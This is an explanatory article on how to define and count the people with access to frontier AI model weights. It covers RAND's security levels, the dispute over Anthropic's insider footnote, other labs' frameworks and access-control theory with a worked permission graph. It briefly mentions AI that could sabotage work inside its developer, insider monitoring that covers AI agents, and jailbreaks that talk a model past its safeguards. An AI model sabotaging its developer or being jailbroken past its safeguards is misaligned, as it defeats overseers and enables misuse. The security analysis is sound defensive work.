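# Counting who has access to frontier AI model weights: what "access" means and how the definition changes the number

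## Model weights, where they are held, and why people count who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The network passes its input through layers of arithmetic, and the weights set how strongly each part of one layer affects the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. Anyone with a full copy of the trained weights can run the model without its developer, so most companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, keep the weights secret.

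Developers, their critics and standards bodies all make claims about how many people can reach a given model's weights. An access count is the number of people who meet a stated definition of access to a specific model at a specific time. The count depends heavily on the definition, because "access" can mean permission to read a stored file, control of the key that decrypts it, administrator rights on a machine that has the weights loaded, or the ability to run code on such a machine.

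Model weights are stored as one or more large files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND put frontier models in the terabytes (trillions of bytes) and expected them to grow. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3*, its description of the current model of that name, that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. These take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common precision, or 1.4 terabytes when rounded down to four bits per weight. RAND advises defenders to plan around the rounded size because rounded models still work decently. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given word, and a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from just a quarter of such a model.

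RAND considers the large size of the weights an advantage for defenders, since a huge transfer is easier to notice and block. That advantage is limited, because sending the full 5.6 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about twelve and a half hours, and sending the four-bit version would take about three.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

Making the weights takes money, data, research skill and many chips, but using them takes much less. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (pieces of words) once the weights exist. Someone who stole the weights would also need the architecture, the fixed structure they fit into, but more people know it, an engineer could memorize it and take it elsewhere, and it may be possible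 to work it out from the weights.

Those training figures are now old. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That money pays for serving customers as well as for training, so it isn't the cost of any one model, but it gives some idea of the spending a thief would avoid by stealing the weights.

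A thief also avoids the developer's safeguards. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to someone with a private copy. It can't recall the copy either. When the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, Meta could not get them back. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat around the time of Claude 2 that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of his time. He worried less about lost intellectual property than about who might end up with the technology.

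Not everyone shared the worry. William Falcon, who runs the company behind the software framework PyTorch Lightning, told the same outlet that it was "too late", because capable weights were already free to download. A Stanford policy brief of the period found little evidence that open models add much risk beyond what closed models and older technology already pose. Both arguments are about weights that anyone can download, and Clinton agreed that the open models of the day were not the main danger. Once a developer publishes its weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, there is no point in guarding any particular copy or counting who has access, because anyone with enough disk space can get the weights.

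Most people who use a closed model never get access to its weights. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) explains that customers reach a closed model through a paid API (application programming interface), while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. With an API, the customer's text travels to the developer's machines, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. An employee who talks to the company's model all day through a chat window likewise uses it without holding a copy of its weights.

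Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers, so that the new one picks up the same abilities without anyone copying the weights. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its attack routes because its scope covers mimicry as well as copying. An access count should leave it out, because the distiller ends up with different weights and including it would mean counting every paying customer.

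### One copy, from training to serving

A model starts out on a training cluster, a large group of machines fitted with accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic. No single chip has room for a whole frontier model, so each holds a slice of the weights, and their values change with every step of training. The weights must be unencrypted while the chips use them, because an ordinary chip cannot do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

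The training program saves its state at intervals because machines fail and a long run is expensive to restart. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, goes to a storage system that normally encrypts it on arrival. A run produces a series of checkpoints. People who speak of access to "the" weights tend to forget them, though the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model.

When training ends, the developer puts the finished weights into an archive, where they are about as safe as they will ever be. RAND calls for strong (256-bit) encryption in storage at the second of its five security levels, with all the keys in a dedicated key management system. Someone who stole the disks without a key could not read the weights. At the same level, RAND rules out sending unencrypted weights over public channels, so the copy should stay encrypted in transit as well.

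Model weights are copied to the serving fleet, the machines that respond to customers' requests. Each group of machines fetches the encrypted file, decrypts it with the key and loads the weights into its accelerators, where they stay in usable form for as long as the service is up. A popular model needs many such groups, so there are many copies of its weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but not while they are being used in training or serving.

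Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data such as model weights encrypted or isolated during use, so that even the machine's own administrator should not be able to read it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in its mid-2024 report RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production.

Model weights are often held in several places. RAND considers five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organization runs the model independently. Researchers also copy weights to spare servers for experiments. RAND's second security level allows for such untracked copies, provided the developer either blocks the ones that break its rules or regularly searches for them. Only the third level requires the weights to be kept in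 a small number of centrally managed places. One forgotten, badly guarded copy can undo an otherwise thorough defense, and it can also make an access count based only on the official copies badly wrong.

### Accounts, permissions and root

People reach all these copies through accounts, the identities a computer system recognizes when somebody logs in. Each account has permissions that determine what it can do, such as read a folder, start a job or approve a change. Under the principle of least privilege, which RAND expects even at its lowest level, an account gets only the permissions its owner's work requires.

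Root access, which means full administrator rights on a machine, is hard to reconcile with that principle. A person with root can generally read the machine's files, inspect what its programs hold in memory and turn off the restrictions on other users, but somebody needs that access to fix the machine.

The number of accounts can differ from the number of people because one engineer may have several accounts, and software has its own. Software accounts, known as non-human identities, act without a person operating them. Permissions can also combine to give someone indirect access. For example, an engineer who is not allowed to read the weights may be allowed to change the program that reads them. An access path is a chain of permissions or actions that leads from a person to the weights.

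A person has authorized access if the developer has deliberately given them permission to use or read the weights and recorded it. A person has effective access if they could in practice obtain a usable copy by any route, authorized or not. A developer with decent records can list the people it has authorized, but finding everyone with effective access requires tracing the routes by which someone could obtain a copy.

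### What a count is for

One reason to count is to judge the risk from a disloyal employee. The experts in the RAND study generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of danger. A foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee, threaten their family, or train a promising candidate years before the job interview. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting people who know these methods. Each additional person with access gives a foreign service another potential target and the employer another person to screen.

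An outsider can use an employee's stolen login to reach the weights without the employee's help. The breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. Assessing this risk requires knowing how many logins an attacker would have to steal, and whose. Defenses against insiders and outsiders overlap a good deal because, as RAND points out, measures that restrain an insider also restrain an intruder posing as one.

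Outsiders also use counts to check a developer's security promises. Several developers have published policies that call for stronger protection of more capable models, but outsiders can't easily tell what that protection amounts to. A headcount seems like something a layperson can check, though people can still disagree about whom to include, as in the dispute over Anthropic's commitments.

Each reason for counting may need its own definition of access. Suppose ten people can read the encrypted file, three others control the key, and there is no other way to get the weights. Nobody can take a usable copy alone. A thief would need two logins, one from each group, so all thirteen people are possible targets. A promise that "only ten people can read the stored weights" would also be true.

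### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from a 2024 RAND report. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
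|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, an access log, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage locations, no direct read access even for authorized users |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
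| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The report's threat models include insiders only from SL3 up, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer could therefore meet SL2 and have no defense against a disloyal employee. The report also describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer that announces "SL3" has not necessarily passed any formal assessment. It judged SL5 unachievable in 2024 and likely to require help from national security agencies.

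The report lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from password guessing to military takeover. (Press coverage of an earlier version put the number at about 40.) Many of these vectors are single steps rather than complete ways of stealing the weights, and one path to the weights may combine several. RAND scored an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker toward the weights, even when other attacks had to follow.

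*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same organization, extends the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. It defines five parallel levels and 44 attack vectors, and renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level". A developer can gather its weights onto guarded servers, but insights are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT. A hidden microphone can pick up an insight but not five terabytes of weights, and this difference is a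 large part of why counting the people who can reach weights is feasible.

RAND advises developers to reduce the number of people with authorized access, which it considers a critical part of protection against insiders at SL3, and it sets separate numerical caps for different kinds of access. Its experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless it is cut aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought a cut that large was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. To ease the conflict, RAND suggests letting researchers work through narrow interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. Anyone counting access must then decide whether to include researchers who use such an interface.

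## What developers have said about who can reach their weights

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a definition of insider access to model weights into its main safety policy. People then disagreed about whom the definition covered. One critic estimated 50 to 100 people on one reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on another. Anthropic did not give a figure.

### The May 2025 change

In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In 2025 the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that a model needs once its abilities pass certain thresholds. For the security half of the third level, ASL-3, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams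 and Anthropic's own employees. The commitment excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees by rewriting a footnote in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025. The new footnote defines a "basic" insider as someone with no access, persistent or time-limited, to "systems that process model weights". A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, out of scope. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

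The footnote doesn't define a system that processes model weights. Serving machines and training clusters must qualify, but a storage server that holds an encrypted copy might not. It's also unclear what counts as access to such a system. An administrator has root on it, a researcher submits jobs to it, and a technician may be able to log in only to check the hardware. An outsider can't tell from the text which of these people count as sophisticated insiders.

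Anthropic (2026) calls the revision minor in its public log of changes to the policy. Its reasoning, given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that theft of the weights matters little to the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. One danger was that amateurs would get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That would require large numbers of people to use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) than through theft. The other danger was AI that can do a junior researcher's job, where Anthropic worried about sabotage inside the company by the AI itself.

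On the first danger, Anthropic added that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" made no significant difference to the risk. It gave no figure more specific than "relatively small." Employees capable of theft have effective access to the weights, so they are a different group from the one in the footnote, which is defined by access to certain machines.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. In the announcement, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights, and said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. Its October 2024 plans, which it called non-binding, included ending persistent high-privilege access to the weights and giving researchers tools that don't touch the weights directly. Moving employees from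 persistent to temporary access would not have shrunk the excluded group, because an employee who can request temporary access also counts as a sophisticated insider.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected to the change the day after the Opus 4 release. He doubted that it was minor, because nobody outside the company knew what fraction of employees could get the relevant access. He guessed that people with access to "systems that process model weights" included any employee who can operate on the weights other than through a trusted, locked-down API, in which case the exclusion might cover a high fraction of technical staff.

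Researchers at a frontier developer train models, adjust them and study their internals, and they can't do most of that work through a chat window. Greenblatt's definition includes most of these researchers if they work directly on the machines, but excludes most of them if they use the narrow interfaces that RAND suggests.

Greenblatt pointed out that criminal groups commonly hack insiders and use their access. If the promise didn't cover much of the technical staff, he found it hard to believe that Anthropic was highly protected against organized crime, which was on its own list of attackers. He also argued that employees would find it harder to object to weak security. Security-minded engineers can judge the company's defenses by asking how easily they could take the weights themselves, but they have less basis for complaint if the policy allows this to be easy.

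He rejected Anthropic's reasons as well. ASL-3 security had to last until models reached the next threshold, and by then, he argued, they might be speeding up AI research so much that a state or a careless competitor would badly want a copy. Even if thieves took the weights for reasons unrelated to weapons, the model could still spread to people who wanted weapons.

The timing also bothered him. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. Anthropic lowered the standard a week before the launch, which suggested to him that the company might not have met the old one. He listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that had met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. He also credited Anthropic with publishing its changes, and thought most other companies' commitments were worse. His complaint about the undefined phrase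 is much stronger than his suspicion about compliance, which rests on little more than the timing. Anyone can check the complaint against the text, and Anthropic could have answered it with one more sentence.

### Habryka and the cloud providers

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, applied the policy to the companies that host Claude. He published his argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude in its data centers, as Amazon and Google already did.

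Habryka inferred that many Amazon and Google data centers held copies of Claude's weights, because customers could buy Claude through both companies' clouds in many regions. A senior executive at a provider could give a team practically unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams employed by its own suppliers, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

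Some readers found the scenario absurd. One replied that stealing a customer's weights would be a felony, and that being caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it. Another pointed out that Amazon designs its cloud hardware so that no operator can read customers' data, and that standing next to a server doesn't give someone access to what is on it. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within the next year. His complaint was that Anthropic had made a promise about classes of attacker, with no exemption for those unlikely to try. He didn't call the company reckless, and he wasn't sure that better security there would even be good for the world.

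Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deploys models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. He would not discuss particular partners. His answer made clear that the standard applied to clouds, but not which of a cloud provider's staff it was supposed to stop. Habryka accepted that security staff can't explain everything in public without helping attackers, but he remained skeptical because he had only Clinton's word to go on.

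### Fifty people or three thousand

Unlike Clinton, Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, wrote that the May 14 footnote put a provider's rogue executives out of scope. This reading works only if "insider" includes people at other companies, which Karnofsky considered a natural use of the word. He cited the definition of an insider threat from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons wherever they work, and that the company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. Habryka replied that he had asked five to fifteen people about the policy and was confident Karnofsky's reading was the unusual one. To him, "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors.

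Habryka then estimated that Karnofsky's definition, as he understood it, made about 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders. Habryka and the people he had consulted had pictured 50 to 100. He didn't show how he arrived at either range, and Anthropic confirmed neither. Even if both are only roughly right, the same footnote yields counts that differ by a factor of 20 to 60.

Karnofsky answered that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition, and that he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka objected that the footnote concerned access to systems that process weights, which a data center manager could have without being authorized to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to weights, and said that even after asking around he wasn't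 sure why the footnote was worded as it was.

So six months after Greenblatt had called the phrase unexplained, someone who worked on the policy could not explain it either.

The gap arose because it was unclear whose staff count as insiders and whether "access" means permission to handle the weights or the ability to get onto a machine where they are loaded. Each question has two possible answers, which gives four possible groups, and Anthropic never said which one it meant.

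Karnofsky's clarification also made Habryka's original charge relevant again. If a sophisticated insider is someone with authorized access to the weights, then a data center manager without that authorization is an ordinary attacker, whom Anthropic has promised to keep out. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could do this, but Karnofsky's impression was that it could, and he counted partner employees with physical access but no authorization among the attackers in scope. He added that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know every detail of Anthropic's vetting of its partners' security.

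A developer advertising its security wants a small headcount. But when a developer lists exceptions to a promise, each person it exempts makes the promise easier to keep and less useful. The reading that gives 2,000 to 3,000 people goes a long way toward clearing Anthropic of breaking its promise, but only by exempting thousands of possible thieves. The narrow reading makes the promise more useful, but Anthropic may or may not have kept it.

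Karnofsky also said that a person can have authorized access to weights and still be unable to carry off a copy. The number of authorized people may therefore overstate the number of potential thieves. He added that leaving someone out of the policy's scope doesn't give them permission to take the weights, and that Anthropic would still treat theft by a sophisticated insider as a security incident.

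Habryka's third and final estimate was that hundreds of people in the world, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and the motive to get at Anthropic's weights. He was unsure because he didn't know whom Anthropic had authorized at the other companies. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point, and he had also come to suspect that including so much specific detail in the policy was a mistake.

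### What replaced the wording in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the edition that took effect in July has no definition of an insider. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

The recommendations go much further on insiders. Once AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not do significantly more harm. The controls should also apply to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own.

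The July policy sets one number for staff access to sensitive material. Anthropic must share each full, unredacted Risk Report, its regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, with at least 200 employees. It had previously promised to share these reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, and it said it made the change because it needs to compartmentalize some information as the company grows. The minimum serves openness, since employees who have read the full report can object if the public version is misleading. The policy sets no maximum on the number of people who can reach the weights.

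Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, still repeats the old definition almost word for word in a footnote on weight security, without explaining the phrase that had caused the trouble. A list of excluded attackers one page earlier mentions only insiders with persistent access, so the report isn't quite consistent about people who have to request access.

Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also changed. In 2025 it argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In the Risk Report it wrote that defending against them, and against the most capable state attackers, would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The second reason is more candid, and it is more useful for counting because a count of sophisticated insiders would be a count of people Anthropic does not claim it could stop.

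The same report gives figures for other kinds of access. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters that block help with biological weapons, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions, not counting government customers with security clearances. Anthropic lists ten controls in its account of weight security but doesn't say how many people can reach the weights. Citing public safety, it redacted part of the passage on how employees approve each other's requests for access, so the report may contain a figure that outsiders can't see. The report also lists where each model is available. Claude Opus 4.6 was available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, which fits the first step of Habryka's argument.

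Anthropic keeps its dated security goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the October 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026), the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. By July 2027 it wants to have made most of a long list of security improvements. It has added goals for the physical security of data centers because it is now building its own. The headline goals cover hardening and monitoring but don't include a cap on the number of people with access.

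One candidate project might have directly reduced the number of people with access. The February 2026 list of ideas in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) included a pilot in which everyone would work with the models through APIs, even for internal research and training, and nobody would handle raw weights. If the whole company worked that way and the APIs were secure, few people other than those who run the machines would count as sophisticated insiders under Greenblatt's reading. In April Anthropic chose two other projects, a small mock-up of research under extreme security and a method for proving which weights produced a given output.

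Product names are a poor guide to who can reach a model's weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, while Fable 5 has identical weights behind broader filters. The invitations limit who may use the model without those filters, but not who can reach the weights, since anyone with access to Fable 5's weights also has Mythos 5's.

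The opposite mistake is to treat any unauthorized use of a model as access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The lapse was serious and the route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

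### Other developers

Other companies have mostly described their limits by role. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would restrict a model it judged high-risk to a core research team, and a model it judged critical to a small, unspecified number of experts. Meta referred to access to the model, which could mean using it or holding its weights.

Microsoft's framework from the same month was more exact about what was being accessed. Microsoft planned to limit access to the weights of high-risk models to core research, safety and security teams. At a company as large as Microsoft, those teams could be a few dozen people or many hundreds.

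In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its own set of security levels. At one level, nobody outside the core research team could access a model's raw weights on their own unless there was a business need. In later versions, the company referred to RAND's security levels instead. This change ties its commitments to a public scale but gives readers less information about which staff have access.

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to the storage holding its sensitive research weights required approval from more than one person. That requirement doesn't establish how many employees have access. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Amazon's February 2025 framework relies on the security of the company's own cloud.

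Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ. None of the editions described here includes a headcount, and no frontier developer is known to have published the number of people who can reach its weights. A phrase like "core research team" loosely defines a group. Outsiders can only guess its size, but an auditor with the staff list and the permission records could probably work it out within a day or two.

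## A definition of effective access and a way to compute the count

The dispute over Anthropic's footnote was about whose staff count as insiders and what "access" means. A definition has to settle several other questions before two auditors with the same records would get the same number.

### What a definition has to fix

A definition of effective access has to specify both which people and which copies of the weights it covers. It could cover only the archived file, or also the copies on the serving fleet, the late checkpoints and any duplicates researchers have made.

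The count also depends on the operation, because using a model, reading its weights, copying them out and altering them are different powers. Someone who can overwrite the file without being able to read it could sabotage the model but not steal it. RAND notes that most uses of the weights don't require flexible read access to all of them, so many more people may use a model than can copy it. The rest of this section is about copying.

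A definition of effective access should specify how much of the weights a person must be able to copy. Requiring a complete copy excludes an engineer who can get into one machine holding an eighth of the model, even though part of a model may be worth stealing.

The period a count covers can also change the result. A count for noon on a particular Tuesday will usually be lower than a count of everyone who had access at some point in the year. Software accounts also gain and lose permissions. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) examines a large installation of Microsoft's Azure cloud and reports recurring patterns of escalating permissions that a single snapshot doesn't show.

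Finally, a definition has to say how many accomplices a person may have. With all these choices made, the access count is

N = |{ p ∈ P : p belongs to a minimal successful group of at most k + 1 people }|

Here P is the set of people covered, k is the number of accomplices allowed, and the vertical bars mean "the number of members in". A group is successful if its members together can copy the required share of one of the covered copies within the period and any limits on cost, time and detection. A successful group is minimal if removing any one member would make it fail.

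In the earlier case, ten people can read the encrypted file and three others control the key. N is 0 if no accomplices are allowed and 13 if one is. The word "minimal" is needed because otherwise, if even one person could act alone, the whole staff would be counted at k = 1, since anyone could be that person's accomplice.

### The permission graph

To find the successful groups, an auditor can draw a permission graph. Its nodes are people, accounts, machines, keys and files. An arrow from one node to another means the first can read the second (or use it, if it is a key), act as it, or change its permissions. A person has effective access if a path of arrows leads from them to usable weights within the stated limits.

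The arrows have to point in the direction of control. Robbins (2025) explains this in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* for BloodHound, a tool that draws such graphs for company networks. If a user belongs to a group, the arrow goes from the user to the group, because the user gains the group's powers while the group gains no power over the user.

The auditor marks everything a person can reach directly, then everything reachable from those nodes, and continues until nothing new turns up. If the weights are encrypted, the person can get a usable copy only by reaching both the file and the key, or by reaching a machine that holds the decrypted weights in memory, with enough rights to read that memory. To test a group, the auditor starts from all its members at once.

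### An example with eight nodes

Suppose a company has five employees, one encrypted file of weights and one key. A software account called the loader reads the file and uses the key to start the model. The employees, the file, the key and the loader make eight nodes.

| Person | Arrows from this person | Usable copy, acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Can read the file and use the key | Yes, with authorization |
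| Ben | Can act as the loader, whose software he maintains | Yes, through the loader |
| Chloe | Can act as Ana, by resetting her password | Yes, through Ana's permissions |
| Dmitri | Can read the file and change the key's permissions | Yes, once he lets himself use the key |
| Erin | Can read the file | No |

The company has authorized only Ana to read the decrypted weights. Dmitri and Erin handle backups, and the company doesn't count reading the encrypted file as access to the weights. So one person has authorized access and four have effective access. Three people can read the file, but one of them, Erin, can't use it. Two of the four people with effective access can't read the file under their own names.

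Suppose the company notices Dmitri's position and takes away his right to read the file. The count of people who can act alone falls from four to three. But the count with one accomplice allowed rises from four to five, because Dmitri and Erin can now succeed together and each needs the other. Before the change, Dmitri didn't need Erin. The second count rises even though the company is safer, so a count that allows accomplices is easy to misread unless the count for people acting alone appears beside it.

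### The access matrix and the limits of analysis

The theory behind these graphs goes back to the access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson devised around 1970. It is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. The matrix describes a single moment, but subjects can often pass their rights to others, so a subject with an empty cell may later gain a right.

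*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added rules for changing the matrix. In this model, a command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell that didn't have it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands starting from the current matrix could leak a given right.

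They proved that this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses commands that make the matrix imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. The machine reaches its final state exactly when a particular right leaks. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary matrix will leak a right. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the original paper, but its main result stands.

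A company may still be able to find out who could reach its weights, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all possible systems. The proof also needs an unlimited supply of new subjects, whereas a company has one system with particular rules and a finite number of accounts. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question becomes decidable once nobody can create anything new, although the computation may be impractically slow in the worst case. They expected people who check real systems to work on restricted or individual cases.

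Many of those cases are manageable. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who may use their files. For one classic scheme of this kind, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size. The theorem still gives a company a reason to keep its permission rules simple, because elaborate rules for creating accounts and passing on rights can make an exact answer slow or impossible to compute.

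The two papers also disagree about how to treat trusted people, which affects the count. An owner can always grant a right to someone else, so a test that includes the owner will nearly always report a possible leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing it. Li and Tripunitara object that someone else may still use a trusted subject as an intermediary, so they keep trusted subjects in the system and assume only that these subjects won't start any changes. In the eight-node example, deleting Ana because she is honest would also delete Chloe's route, even though Chloe can reset Ana's password without Ana's help.

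### Take-grant, theft and conspirators

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) showed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that the question becomes easy under a simpler set of rules. In their take-grant model, users and objects are nodes in a graph, and the arrows between them carry rights. A user with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that node has, and a user with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the user has. Users can also create new nodes and remove rights. The time needed to decide whether a user could ever obtain a given right over something is proportional to the size of the graph, even though there is no limit on the number of new nodes.

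When two users cooperate, either can get rights from the other, whichever way the arrow between them points. Suppose Xavier can take rights from Yara, but Yara has no power over Xavier. She can still get a right from him. She creates a new object, and he takes from her the right to grant things to it. He then grants the object the right she wants, and she takes that right from the object. An auditor who checks only what Yara can do to Xavier would miss this transfer.

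That analysis assumes that everybody helps. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, asked whether a thief could get a right if none of its original holders would give it away. Roughly, he proved that theft is possible exactly when the thief can obtain the take right over one of those holders. His definition still allows a holder to be tricked into granting some other right that makes the theft possible. For example, a researcher who would never hand over the weights might give a colleague control of her machine to fix a fault.

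Snyder also worked out how many people have to act. He gave each user an access set, which contains the user and the nodes that the user can directly pass rights to or take rights from. He then linked two users if their sets overlap at a node through which a right can pass. He proved that the smallest number of conspirators needed is the number of users on the shortest chain from the holder to the recipient. In an example from UC Davis' *Lecture 3, April 3* (2026), a right passes from one user to another through two more, so four people have to act.

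Snyder's chain needs adjusting for weights because it begins with a holder who cooperates, and a cooperative holder of the weights needs no accomplices. The more useful question is how many people it takes to get a copy when none of them could get one alone, as with Dmitri and Erin after the fix. The same mathematics can help after a theft. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) used it to narrow down who could have taken part.

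Data can also move without any change in permissions. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives the example of showing a document to someone who has no authority to read it. He added rules for such cases. One rule is that if a user can read one place and write to another, information can flow from the first to the second. A permission graph for weights needs arrows for these flows. If a backup program puts decrypted weights in a shared folder, everyone who can read the folder has effective access, whatever the permissions on the original file.

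The take-grant model is too crude to describe a real company. Dacier and Deswarte object in *Privilege Graph* that its users must grant all their rights or none. In their graph, each node is a set of privileges, and an arrow means that whoever can acquire the first set can acquire the second. Answering the safety question then means searching for a path, as it does in the permission graph used here.

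### What current tools compute

Companies can already buy or download software that does part of this work. NCC Group's Principal Mapper (pmapper) covers AWS, Amazon's cloud, where a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. To find who can perform an action, the tool checks each user and role, along with any others that user or role can act as. If the eight-node company ran on AWS and set its permissions there, this kind of check could find Ben's route.

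AWS (2025) added a similar feature to Access Analyzer in June 2025. The feature evaluates all the relevant policies together and lists the users and roles inside an organization that can reach a chosen resource. The resources can be storage buckets, database tables or database snapshots, so the list doesn't cover an administrator who reads weights from a running machine's memory. Someone also has to work out which people can use each of the listed users and roles. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*, the tool returns an error if more than 3,000 users and roles can reach a critical resource.

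*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) estimates that its method needs about 10,000 operations for 1,000 users, which a computer can do in well under a second. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed, because errors in the graph can make the count too high or too low.

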